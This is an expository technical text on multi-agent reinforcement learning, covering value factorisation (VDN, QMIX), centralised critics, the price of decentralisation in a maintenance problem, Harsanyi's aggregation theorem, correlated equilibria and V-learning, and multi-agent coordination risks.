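Whether a team can be controlled centrally depends on what each agent knows when it has to act, including any messages and commands that have arrived by then. An agent can carry out its part of a central policy only if that part is the same in all situations it cannot tell apart. The agents therefore have to decide separately, and lose reward by doing so, exactly when every optimal central policy requires some agent to act differently in two situations it cannot tell apart.

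The rescuers meet this condition if they cannot talk. Every optimal central policy sends both rescuers left when both signals point left, and right when both point right. To match such a policy, a rescuer who knows only its own signal must always follow that signal. But then the rescuers split up when their signals differ, which no optimal central policy has them do. If each rescuer could see both signals, or if they shared a single signal, the condition would fail and they could match the central controller.

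Many teams cannot pool what their members see because the members have no way to communicate. Teams that can communicate may still be unable to pool what they see in time, if sending a report and receiving a command takes longer than an agent has to react. For example, a car 2 metres from an obstacle cannot wait for an answer if it will travel 3 metres before the answer arrives. If messages would arrive in time but sending them reduces the reward, the agents can choose to decide separately, and should do so when a message would reduce the expected reward by more than its information would add.

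Radio signals between Earth and Mars take roughly 3 to 22 minutes each way, so a rover that starts to slip on a slope has to stop its own wheels, although the rule it follows may well have come from the control centre.

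## Training together and acting separately

A control centre that writes a rover's rules can use far more information than the rover will have when it follows them. Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) applies this idea to learning. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm may use every agent's observations and actions, the true state and anything else the simulator can provide. It must produce one policy per agent, and each policy may use only that agent's history. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, calls CTDE methods the most common type in multi-agent reinforcement learning, although he knows of no formal definition of CTDE.

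According to Amato, few methods train a central controller and then split its policy among the agents, because the action the controller chooses for one agent usually depends on what another has observed. Most methods either learn a joint value function made up of one part per agent or train separate policies using a shared critic that evaluates the agents' actions.

### Adding up separate values

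Value-decomposition networks (VDN), which started the current line of work in 2017, approximate the joint value by a sum:

$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i, a_i).$$

Here $h_i$ is agent $i$'s own history, $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of all the histories, and each $Q_i$ is a neural network. In training, the algorithm adds up the networks' outputs for the actions the agents took and adjusts all the networks to bring the total closer to the usual Q-learning target, so the designer does not have to specify how much of the reward each agent earned.

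The sum is largest when each term is largest, so the algorithm can find the maximum in the target one agent at a time, without searching the joint actions. After training, each agent keeps its own network and takes the action with the highest output. Only the sum of these outputs has to match the team's return, so a single agent's output isn't a forecast of that return.

QMIX, from 2018, replaces the sum with a more flexible function. A mixing network takes the agents' values and produces the joint value, and its weights can't be negative. Raising one agent's value can then never lower the total:

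$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

This monotonic form still lets each agent maximise separately. Another network sets the mixing weights according to the true state, so an agent's contribution can count for more in some states than in others. The agents don't need the mixing network or the state when they act.

The extra flexibility matters even when VDN ranks the actions correctly. Suppose agent 1 chooses which of two games the team will play, and then each agent chooses between two actions. The first game always gives a reward of 7. The second gives 8 if both agents choose their second action, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. The best additive fit to the second game, with all four joint actions weighted equally, assigns 6.5 to the joint action whose reward is 8. It still ranks that joint action first, but agent 1 compares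 7 with 6.5 and picks the wrong game. A monotonic function can match all four rewards. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained VDN and QMIX on a two-step game of this kind, with purely random exploration, and only QMIX learned the right values.

### When the best parts make the best whole

Both methods rely on a condition that researchers call individual-global-max, or IGM. Each agent's best action, judged by its own values, must be its part of the best joint action:

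$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \Big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1, a_1),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n, a_n)\Big).$$

A sum or a monotonic function of the $Q_i$ always meets this condition for the joint value it represents, but that value may differ from the true one. *QMIX* (2018) states that the method can't exactly represent a value in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment.

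The climbing game, where both agents earn 11 by choosing A but lose 30 if one of them chooses B instead, is such a case. Suppose the agents try all nine joint actions equally often and VDN minimises the squared error. The best additive fit for a cell is then its row average plus its column average minus the overall average. For (A, A) this gives $-6.33 - 6.33 + 3.44 = -9.2$. The table shows every fitted value, with the true payoff in brackets:

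| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | −9.2 (11) | −8.6 (−30) | −1.2 (0) |
| Agent 1: B | −10.6 (−30) | −9.9 (7) | −2.6 (0) |
| Agent 1: C | 0.8 (0) | 1.4 (6) | 8.8 (5) |

Both agents choose C and earn 5. More data wouldn't help, because this is the best fit a sum can achieve. The best joint action gets one of the lowest values in the fit, because A's contribution to the sum depends only on how A does on average.

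When Bhustali and colleagues trained VDN on this game, its best run settled on the cell worth 6 and still estimated the value of (A, A) as −8.95. Their agents explored less as training went on, so the data came increasingly from the joint actions they already favoured. This probably explains why the result differs from the uniform fit.

QMIX can rank (A, A) first, but only by misvaluing other joint actions. If agent 1 prefers A to B, a monotonic function must value A at least as highly as B whatever agent 2 does. But when agent 2 plays B, the true payoffs are −30 for A and 7 for B, so the function must get at least one of them badly wrong. Bhustali and colleagues' best QMIX run valued (A, A) at 11.1, three other cells at about 1.7 and the remaining five, including those worth 6 and 7, at −9.5. These values almost exactly match the best monotonic fit that ranks A first for both agents, which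 has a total squared error of about 1,460. A monotonic fit that ranks C first for both has an error of only 997. With uniform exploration, minimising the error therefore favours a fit that doesn't rank the best joint action first, and few of the QMIX runs found that action.

### Looser forms

Weighted QMIX tries to repair this by giving good joint actions more weight in the error. According to Amato, some set of weights always makes the agents' separate choices optimal, but choosing it would require already knowing the best joint action, so the algorithm uses estimates. QPLEX splits each agent's value into the value of its best action and the shortfall of the action it took, then multiplies each shortfall by a positive weight that may depend on the whole joint action. In principle, it can represent every joint value that satisfies the IGM condition, including that of the climbing game, where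 each agent only needs to rank A first. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) notes that this generality makes the network more complex. Amato adds that in practice QPLEX's weights depend on the state instead of the agents' histories, which makes it somewhat less general.

Even a fully general way of combining separate values would not help the two rescuers with private signals, because no pair of separate rules matches their best central policy, so the IGM condition fails.

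It is hard to tell in advance how much a given factorisation will lose. Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2021), in *Analysing factorizations of action-value networks for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning*, compare the problem to predicting how well a linear regression will fit, and say that no existing method can solve it. In one of their test games, a team divides between two small pubs and earns a higher reward the more evenly it splits. Both pubs are equally good on average, so an additive fit gives no agent a reason to prefer either. They found that terms covering two or three agents often represented such games much better than additive fits did, and learned faster than one network for the whole joint action.

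### A shared critic

Policy-gradient methods usually train two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how good the actor's choices are. Training uses these estimates to adjust the actor. The critic isn't needed after training, so it can use information that an actor won't have when it acts. A team can therefore have separate actors, each using only its own history, and one centralised critic that takes in all their histories and actions.

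Two methods made this popular in 2017. MADDPG, by Lowe and colleagues, was built for continuous actions such as steering angles, and gave each agent its own centralised critic so that agents could have different rewards. COMA used one critic and tried to work out each agent's contribution. It compares the value of the joint action with the average value if that agent had drawn its action afresh and the others had kept theirs:

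$$A_i(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q(\mathbf{h}, a_i', \mathbf{a}_{-i}).$$

If the agents in the climbing game play at random and land on (A, B), they receive a reward of −30. Against B, agent 1's three actions are worth −5.7 on average, so COMA gives its choice of A an advantage of $-30 + 5.7 = -24.3$. MAPPO, which combines PPO with a centralised critic, has largely replaced both methods. However, Amato reports that it usually does about as well on standard benchmarks as IPPO, whose critic uses only one agent's history.

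Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) help explain this similarity in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that once the critics have learned the correct values, both kinds push the actors in the same direction on average. In the climbing game, the centralised critic learns that (A, A) is worth 11, but this helps the actors no more than it helped the joint-action learners. Against a partner who plays at random, the critic's values for A average −6.3, the same value that agent 1's own critic would learn. Over 50 runs of each method, teams with either kind of critic settled on the cell worth 5, while a central controller always found the one worth 11.

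They also proved that a centralised critic makes the updates at least as noisy as separate critics do. Suppose two agents are making breakfast, with agent 1 choosing the food and agent 2 the drink. Cereal with milk is worth 3, pickles with vodka 1, and the other combinations nothing. If agent 2 picks its drink at random, agent 1's own critic values cereal at 1.5 every time. The centralised critic returns 3 or 0, depending on the drink, and the actor has to average out this variation over many updates.

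On most of the larger tasks, the two kinds of critic did about equally well, and where they differed, the separate critics usually did better. In the tiger problem, the team with the centralised critic stopped listening and immediately opened an agreed door. But the proofs assume perfect critics, and a separate critic is often harder to learn because its targets shift whenever another agent changes its policy. In practice, the choice is between the noisier updates of a centralised critic and the less accurate values of separate ones.

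A critic that sees the true state but not the histories has a worse problem. The tiger is either left or right, so the critic learns only two values. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the critic assigns no value to what the agents learn by listening. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) proved in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the resulting bias can be arbitrarily large, and they recommend giving the critic both the state and the histories. They found no significant difference between critics on most benchmarks, many of which have so little hidden information that the bias hardly shows.

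### Measuring the price of decentralisation

Most comparisons between these methods show only which one did best. The maintenance problem that Bhustali and colleagues studied also shows how far each method falls short of a near-optimal central policy.

The system has four components with one agent each. A component is undamaged, badly damaged or failed, and at every time step its agent can do nothing, inspect it or repair it. This gives $3^4 = 81$ joint actions. Repairs cost between 30 and 90, and inspections between 3 and 8. Mobilising a crew costs another 4, so agents can save by timing their work together. Components wear out randomly and independently. An agent learns about its component's condition only by inspecting it, and the inspection can be wrong. The largest cost is for system failure, at 750 times its probability.

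The system runs as long as at least $k$ of its four components work. Its redundancy varies with $k$, from none at $k = 4$ to the most at $k = 1$, where any single working component is enough.

A planner called SARSOP, which solves POMDPs approximately, supplied the central benchmark. The price of decentralisation is the extra cost relative to that benchmark:

$$\Delta_{\text{dec}} = \frac{C_{\text{dec}} - C^*}{C^*} \times 100\%,$$

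where $C_{\text{dec}}$ is the expected cost of the learned policy and $C^*$ that of the best central one. Bhustali and colleagues trained nine algorithms ten times each on every version of the system. They evaluated each run at 11 points, with 100,000 simulated episodes per evaluation, and kept its best policy. The table gives the loss in per cent for the best run of each algorithm, worked out from the costs they report:

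| Algorithm | Sees when acting | Chooses | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | everything | joint action | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| JAC | everything | joint action | 1.0 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| DCMAC | everything | each action independently | 6.8 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| IACC (central critic) | own component | own action | 6.3 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| MAPPO (central critic) | own component | own action | 7.4 | 6.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
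| IPPO (own critic) | own component | own action | 8.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| IAC (own critic) | own component | own action | 14.9 | 5.8 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| QMIX | own component | own action | 12.5 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| VDN | own component | own action | 15.4 | 7.5 | 1.8 | −0.1 |

The last seven rows have an average loss of 0.3% without redundancy and 10.3% with full redundancy. Bhustali and colleagues count DCMAC as decentralised because it factorises the choice, although it uses full information. Without DCMAC, the mean at $k=1$ would be 10.9%. IACC has the best policy that acts on local information alone, with a loss of 6.3%. All nine algorithms still beat the best simple rule for inspections and repairs, which costs 39% more than the benchmark at $k=1$.

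The value-factorisation methods change rank the most. QMIX and VDN are the best at $k=3$ and $k=4$ but among the worst at $k=1$. A small example shows why. Two components have failed, repairing them costs 1 and 2, and a system failure costs 20. If the system needs both components, both agents should repair. If it needs only one, agent 1 should repair and agent 2 should do nothing. In both systems, an additive fit with uniform weights values repairing above doing nothing, by $20/2 - 1 = 9$ for agent 1 and $20/2 - 2 = 8$ for agent 2. Both agents therefore always repair, which in the redundant system costs 3 instead of 1.

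Bhustali and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they conclude that QMIX can't represent the best joint action in the redundant system either. A monotonic function can rank "only agent 1 repairs" first if it gives "nobody repairs" and "only agent 2 repairs" the same value, say −11, when they are worth −20 and −2. But a function in which both agents prefer repair has errors of at most 1, so a learner that minimises the error will tend to choose that one instead.

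Under the best IACC policy, agents coordinate without seeing each other's components. Agents 3 and 4 have the components that are most expensive to repair, and they let those components fail. Agents 1 and 2 never inspect, and each repairs its component every five steps, on staggered schedules. They keep to these schedules without seeing a clock, because each agent's belief about its component changes in the same way after every repair and triggers the next one at the right time.

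### Missing information and separate choices

Agents that act separately have less information than a central controller, and nobody chooses their actions jointly. DCMAC makes it possible to study each difference on its own, because it has all the information but draws each component's action independently.

The climbing game is the clearest case because there is nothing to observe, so no agent lacks information. Bhustali and colleagues had the algorithms play it for 25 rounds, for a maximum total of $25 \times 11 = 275$. The two learners that choose whole joint actions consistently earned 275. DCMAC consistently earned 175, or 7 per round, and IACC often did too. This 36% shortfall comes entirely from factorising the choice.

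In the maintenance problem with full redundancy, DCMAC loses 6.8% and the joint learners about 1%. DCMAC's ten runs cost between 53.8 and 54.2, and DDQN's ten between 50.8 and 51.3, so chance can't explain the gap. The benchmark policy maintains components 1 and 2, while DCMAC's best run maintains only component 2. Four of JAC's ten runs cost about as much as DCMAC's, and the worst of them also maintained only component 2. A learner that chooses jointly can thus end up with the same poor policy, but most runs did not.

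DCMAC can still represent an optimal policy after factorising the choice, because some optimal central policy is deterministic and independent draws can reproduce a deterministic policy exactly. DCMAC's loss must therefore arise in learning, where each component's action probabilities change separately in response to the same reward. The rescuers' loss comes from missing information instead, and would remain even if they had the best possible separate policies.

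Subtracting one loss from the other doesn't isolate the effect of missing information. At $k=1$, five of the six algorithms that observe only one component per agent did worse than DCMAC, by 0.7 to 8.6 percentage points, but the sixth, IACC, did half a point better. These algorithms also differ in how they learn, which evidently matters at least as much as what they observe.

The measured losses include learning error. At $k=3$, both joint learners lose more than 2.5%, although they have every advantage of central control, and most of the separate learners do better. A 2% loss at $k=3$ is therefore weak evidence about the effect of decentralisation. The benchmark is uncertain too. SARSOP ran out of time after 48 hours, and at $k=1$ its lower bound on the cost was 43.7, while its policy achieved 50.4. If the true optimum lies near the lower bound, every loss at $k=1$ is considerably larger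 than the table shows.

The study is also limited by size. Bhustali and colleagues could compute the benchmark for at most four components, and they leave open how far separately acting agents would fall short of it in larger systems. The finding that this shortfall grows with redundancy does look solid, because it appeared again with two and three components, and when they halved the failure penalty and dropped the mobilisation charge.

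### Factorising the choices of a single agent

A single agent can have the same difficulty if it makes several choices at once, such as where to aim and whether to fire. Because it sees everything, its only reason to split the decision is to limit the number of combinations. Flavin and Sen (2026) used the multi-agent methods for this purpose in *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces*. They compared independent choices, additive and monotonic values, sequential choice and full joint choice in 220 configurations, each run five times. The tests covered three families of learning algorithm and included a task in which one network moves up to four particles that push boulders.

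The largest effect appeared in a test task built to isolate credit assignment. The agent makes two choices with five options each. At every step, only one of them matters much, adding 1 to the reward if right and subtracting 1 if wrong. The other subtracts 0.1 unless the agent leaves it at zero. PPO with an ordinary critic, which gives one value per state, reached an average reward of 6.7 over 16 runs. With a critic that also learned a separate term for each choice, it reached between 82 and 89. Flavin and Sen explain that under the ordinary critic, the large changes in reward from the important choice obscure the small penalty on the other one. Additive and monotonic critics did about equally well, which makes sense in a task whose reward is a sum.

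Sequential choice, where each part of the action can depend on the parts already chosen, performed best overall on the practical tasks. With PPO, however, the factored critics did better and needed less computation. Monotonic mixing had some of the best individual results, but with Q-learning it got worse as the number of actions grew. Flavin and Sen suspect that either the mixing network was too small or the values were too high, and they advise against monotonic mixing for large action sets.

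Under PPO, full joint choice lagged behind the other methods. Flavin and Sen attribute this to the number of joint actions, which is between 300 and about 6,000 in most of their tasks, and to the modest size of their networks. Bhustali and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their joint learners were clearly the best at $k=1$, but their system has only 81 joint actions. The two studies' tasks differ in too many other ways to show where between 81 and 6,000 joint choice loses its advantage. Flavin and Sen also did not isolate situations like the climbing game, in which choosing jointly should help most, and they leave for future work the question of which methods find the better of several stable solutions.

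Factorisation isn't always faster either. A joint network needs far more arithmetic, but a graphics processor can do it in one large operation, whereas sequential choice must finish each part before starting the next. Flavin and Sen note that the joint network often picks its action sooner, as long as it fits in memory.

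## When the agents have different goals

Nearly all the methods so far rely on a common reward, which gives each joint action a single score. If each agent has its own reward, a joint action has a list of scores, which a controller cannot maximise. For example, one joint action might give two agents scores of 3 and 1, while another gives them 1 and 3. To choose between them, the controller needs a rule that turns each list into one number.

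### One number from several rewards

Adding up the agents' rewards gives a central controller no guidance in a zero-sum game, where agent 2's reward $r_2$ is always $-r_1$, because every joint action has a total of 0. Weighting the rewards doesn't help much either. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the total is $w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 = (w_1 - w_2)\,r_1$, so the controller maximizes the reward of whichever agent has the larger weight, which minimizes the other's.

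Pure conflict is rare, though. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, point out that there are 144 different games with two players and two actions each, if only the players' rankings of the outcomes matter, and that nearly all of them contain some common interest. In the following game, two agents want to meet but prefer different places. Each cell gives agent 1's reward and then agent 2's:

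| | Agent 2: north | Agent 2: south |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: north | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1: south | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Any sensible controller keeps the agents together, but where it sends them depends on how it weights them. If agent 1 has weight $w$ and agent 2 has weight $1-w$, meeting in the north scores $1 + 2w$ and meeting in the south scores $3 - 2w$. The controller therefore sends both agents north if $w$ is above one half and south if it is below.

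### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

A controller could use some other rule, such as maximising the reward of the worse-off agent. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument against this in 1955. He assumed that each agent ranks lotteries over outcomes by expected utility, and that the controller, or society, does so too. He also assumed that the controller respects unanimity. As *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem* puts this condition, an option that is better for at least one person and worse for no one must win. It follows that the controller's score has the form

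$$W = w_1 U_1 + w_2 U_2 + \dots + w_n U_n,$$

where $U_i$ is agent $i$'s utility and the weights are positive. (A constant may be added, but it never changes a choice.)

The meeting game illustrates the core of the proof. Suppose the agents could also meet at a café halfway, which gives each of them 2. Tossing a coin between north and south also gives each of them 2 on average, so both agents are indifferent between the café and the coin toss, and the controller must be too. The controller ranks lotteries by their expected score, so the coin toss scores the average of north and south, and the café must have the same score. The same reasoning applies to any options and odds. Whenever one option's utilities are a weighted average of other options' utilities, its score must be the same weighted average of their scores, and only a weighted sum of the agents' utilities has this property.

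Suppose the café is slightly worse and gives each agent 1.9. A controller that looks after the worse-off agent would choose it, since north and south each leave one agent with 1. Yet both agents would prefer the coin toss. Under Harsanyi's assumptions, the controller must then rank the coin toss above the café, and so must rank at least one of north and south above it too. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, which applies the theorem to a single AI acting for many people, concludes that the AI's designers should keep the assumptions and drop any separate term for equality. But with equal weights, the coin toss scores the same as going north, although many people would call it fairer. Anyone who thinks this fairness should count has a reason to reject instead the assumption that the controller ranks lotteries by expected score.

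The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, so it doesn't cover agents that disagree about how likely the outcomes are.

### Who sets the weights

Harsanyi's theorem guarantees that weights exist but doesn't determine them, partly because an agent's choices among lotteries reveal its utilities only up to a change of scale. If we multiply all of agent 2's utilities by ten, agent 2 behaves as before, but with equal weights south now scores 31 and north 13. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until somebody decides how to compare the agents' units. The economist Amartya Sen added that the theorem concerns one fixed set of preferences, so it allows the weights to change whenever the preferences do.

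Sen and John Weymark also argued that Harsanyi had not shown that these utilities, which describe choices under risk, measure how well off people are. *Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism* defends Harsanyi by denying that well-being is a precise, independently meaningful quantity that these utilities could fail to measure. Even if this defence succeeds, whoever programs a controller still has to choose the weights.

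The agents have a reason to misreport their utilities. If the controller relies on what agent 2 reports, agent 2 gains by reporting numbers ten times too large. Dafoe and colleagues discuss rules that reward honesty, including the Groves mechanisms, which use payments. Suppose the two agents belong to firms. Firm 1 would pay 5 euros to have the meeting in the north, and firm 2 would pay 3 euros to have it in the south. The controller chooses north and charges firm 1 the 3 euros that this choice costs firm 2. If firm 2 had claimed 6 euros, it would have got the south but paid 5 euros for something worth 3. Neither firm can gain by exaggerating. This method sets the agents' weights by counting every euro equally, which gives a rich owner more influence than a poor one.

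### A mediator that only recommends

Agents that won't hand over control may still accept advice. A mediator draws a joint action at random from a distribution $p$ that everybody knows and tells each agent only its own part. The agents remain free to do something else. If none of them can gain by doing so, $p$ is a correlated equilibrium, an idea that the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In a one-step game, this requires that for every agent $i$, every action $a_i$ that the mediator may recommend to it and every alternative $a_i'$,

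$$\sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} p(a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) - u_i(a_i', \mathbf{a}_{-i})\big] \ge 0,$$

where $u_i$ is agent $i$'s reward.

Take two cars with different owners at a point where two lanes merge. Each can yield or push in:

| | Car 2: yield | Car 2: push |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1: yield | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Car 1: push | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A controller that maximizes the total reward orders both cars to yield, which earns each car 6. A mediator cannot recommend this every time, because a car that expects the other to yield earns 7 by pushing.

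Suppose instead that the mediator picks (yield, yield), (yield, push) and (push, yield) with probability one third each. If car 1 receives "push", car 2 must have received "yield", so obeying earns 7 and disobeying earns 6. If car 1 receives "yield", car 2 is equally likely to yield or push. Obeying then earns $(6+2)/2 = 4$ on average and pushing earns $(7+0)/2 = 3.5$. Car 1 therefore obeys either way, and so does car 2 by symmetry. Each earns 5 on average.

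The advice has to be private. If car 1 could overhear what the mediator tells car 2, it would push whenever car 2 was told to yield. Car 1 obeys "yield" only if, given that advice, the probability that car 2 will also yield is at most two thirds. The mediator can therefore recommend (yield, yield) half the time and each of the two pairs in which one car yields and the other pushes a quarter of the time. This raises the average to 5.25 per car, the highest any mediator can achieve. Without a mediator, the cars can settle on a fixed order, which gives them 2 and 7, or each can independently yield with probability two thirds, which gives them an average of about 4.67.

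In the meeting game, a mediator can do as well as a controller. It can toss a coin to choose a place and tell both agents to go there. An agent that goes elsewhere ends up alone and gets nothing.

Learning theory often uses a weaker condition, the coarse correlated equilibrium, in which an agent must decide whether to follow the mediator before receiving a recommendation. If it declines, it must act independently of the mediator's draw. In a one-step game with two actions per agent, the two conditions are equivalent because, for instance, always pushing differs from obeying only when the advice is to yield. With three or more actions, a coarse correlated equilibrium can include recommendations that an agent would rather ignore after receiving them.

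### Learning an equilibrium from fewer samples

A Markov game is like an MMDP except that each agent has its own reward. The plug-in approach of sampling every joint action in every state still works, but the learner computes an equilibrium of the estimated game instead of an optimal policy. The number of samples it needs still grows exponentially with the number of agents. This problem is called the curse of multiagents, and V-learning avoids it.

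The table compares bounds from Chen and colleagues and from Jin and colleagues. There are $S$ states, an episode has $H$ steps, agent $i$ has $A_i$ actions, and no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own policy. The last column leaves out constants and logarithms and assumes ten agents with five actions each, 100 states, ten steps and $\varepsilon = 1$. The largest possible return is then 10.

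| Method | Finds | Bound | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, with a simulator | Coarse correlated equilibrium | $S H^4 \prod_i A_i / \varepsilon^2$ samples | 9.8 trillion |
| Q-FTRL, with a simulator | Coarse correlated equilibrium | $S H^4 \sum_i A_i / \varepsilon^2$ samples | 50 million |
| V-learning, by playing | Coarse correlated equilibrium | $S H^5 \max_i A_i / \varepsilon^2$ episodes | 50 million |
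| V-learning, by playing | Correlated equilibrium | $S H^5 \max_i A_i^2 / \varepsilon^2$ episodes | 250 million |

Song, Mei and Bai (2021), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, independently reached the same bound for coarse correlated equilibria, and a bound with an extra factor of $H$ for correlated equilibria. With a simulator, any method needs at least about $S H^4 \max_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ samples, or 5 million in the example. Chen and colleagues conjecture that some algorithm can match this limit, but nobody has found one yet.

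V-learning can need more episodes than a method that learns over joint actions. For two agents in a zero-sum game, the best joint-action method that Jin and colleagues cite needs on the order of $S H^3 A_1 A_2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. By these formulas, V-learning needs fewer only if both agents have more than $H^2$ actions, or more than 100 each when episodes last ten steps.

### How separate learners reach an equilibrium

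The method relies on regret. If the agents play a one-step game $T$ times, an agent's regret is what it would have earned by playing its best single action every time, minus what it did earn. No-regret learning rules make an agent's average regret per round shrink towards zero, whatever the other agents do. They shift probability towards actions that have done well, but gradually enough that an opponent cannot exploit the shifts.

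A mediator could pick one of the $T$ past rounds at random and recommend to each agent the action it played in that round. If the others obey, an agent that also obeys earns its average payoff over those rounds, while one that always plays some fixed action earns what that action would have averaged in them. The most an agent can gain by switching to a fixed action is therefore its average regret. Once every agent's average regret is below $\varepsilon$, the record of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium up to an error of $\varepsilon$.

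If rewards are between 0 and 1 and an agent sees only the reward of the action it took, it needs on the order of $A_i/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to get there. This number doesn't depend on how many actions the other agents have, because the guarantee holds for any sequence of rewards, including one that results from other agents' learning. All the agents learn during the same rounds, so the group needs as many rounds as the agent with the most actions.

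V-learning extends this to many states by giving each agent a separate no-regret learner for every state $s$ and time step $h$. The agent also keeps a value $V_h(s)$, which starts at the highest possible return. On each visit it does the following:

1. It draws an action from the learner's current probabilities and observes its own reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
2. It moves $V_h(s)$ towards $r + V_{h+1}(s') + \beta$, where the bonus $\beta$ shrinks with the number of visits and encourages exploration.
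3. It passes $r + V_{h+1}(s')$ to the learner, rescaled as a loss, and the learner adjusts its probabilities.

During training, no agent needs to know what the others did. After training, however, the agents have to reproduce the record of play together, so they share one random number before they start. At each step, they all use this number to pick the same earlier visit to the current state to imitate. They need no mediator or further messages.

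Jin and colleagues present this as a way to save memory, since a table of probabilities for all joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. But each agent has to store its policies from all of training. By their formulas, with the example's 50 million episodes, the stored policies take more memory than the full table when there are fewer than 14 agents.

A correlated equilibrium also requires each agent to have no regret about swaps, such as playing B whenever it played A, which accounts for the extra factor of $\max_i A_i$. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) explains that standard no-regret rules reduce the error in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, and that researchers have been extending faster rates, close to $1/T$, from one-step games to Markov games. Making the error ten times smaller takes 100 times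 as many rounds at the standard rate and about ten times as many at the faster rate.

### Nash equilibria and newer extensions

These results require the shared random number. In a Nash equilibrium, the agents choose independently and none can gain by changing its strategy alone. Song and colleagues cite a proof that finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of agents. This holds even in a one-step game where each agent has only two actions and the rewards contain no noise.

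They also describe an exception, potential games, in which a single function changes by exactly as much as an agent's own return whenever that agent alone changes its policy. Their algorithm finds an approximate Nash equilibrium of such a game in a number of episodes that grows with the sum of the action counts and with $1/\varepsilon^3$. A team with a common reward is the simplest example, since its expected return can serve as the function. Such a team can therefore learn an approximate agent-by-agent optimum in fairly few episodes, though not necessarily its best joint action.

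Two results from 2026 concern agents that don't fully trust their model of the environment. Each agent judges a policy by its worst-case return if the true transition probabilities differ from the model's by up to a fixed amount $\rho$. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives an algorithm for coarse correlated equilibria that needs on the order of

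$$\frac{S H^5 D^4 \max_i A_i}{\varepsilon^4}$$

samples from a simulator, where $D$ is the smaller of $H$ and $1/\rho$ if all agents use the same $\rho$. Earlier guarantees for this setting grew with the product of the action counts. The new bound is still large. With $\rho = 0.2$, the example with ten agents needs about 31 billion samples, and halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies that by 16 instead of the usual four.

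*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) assumes that values are linear in $d$ known features, so its regret bound does not depend on the number of states, which may be infinite. Over $T$ episodes, the total regret is at most on the order of $d \max_i A_i\, H^2 \sqrt{T}$. The bound for an online method from 2025 grows with the number of states times the product of the agents' action counts.

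### An equilibrium can be bad for everyone

All these guarantees concern gains that one agent can make alone. Suppose that two fishing fleets share a lake:

| | Fleet 2: restrain | Fleet 2: overfish |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet 1: restrain | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Fleet 1: overfish | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each fleet earns more by overfishing, whatever the other does, so it would ignore any advice to hold back. The only coarse correlated equilibrium is for both to overfish, and V-learning would lead them to it, for a total reward of 2. A controller that maximizes the total reward would order both to hold back, for a total of 6. The fleets already know everything relevant, so better communication wouldn't help them, as Dafoe and colleagues note about this type of game.

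In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue for this reason that making each AI system faithful to its owner isn't enough. The fleets' software could do exactly what each owner wants and still empty the lake. They cite a 2024 benchmark, GovSim, in which language models shared fish stocks, pastures or the right to pollute. The best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. Those models are far behind today's, so the figure is a poor guide to what current ones would do, but a more capable agent that cares only about its own catch has the same reason to overfish.

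Agents with separate owners can fail to coordinate even when their interests coincide. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Either a single controller or a shared rule about which side to use would have prevented this.

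### The case for and against one controller

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "vertical" problems, where an AI system should do what its one owner wants, from "horizontal" ones, where several owners' preferences count. Central control suits a single owner with many machines. Hammond and colleagues expect that most agents with identical goals will belong to one owner. That owner may still choose separate agents because the task is too complex for one, or because some can carry on if others fail.

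The main reason for separate owners to accept one controller is that it can enforce outcomes like mutual restraint on the lake. But if fleet 1's weight is above 0.6, the controller maximizes the weighted sum by having fleet 1 overfish and fleet 2 restrain. Fleet 2 then earns nothing, although it could have earned 1 by keeping control of its own boats. Its owner should join only if the weights are public and leave the fleet better off than the equilibrium would.

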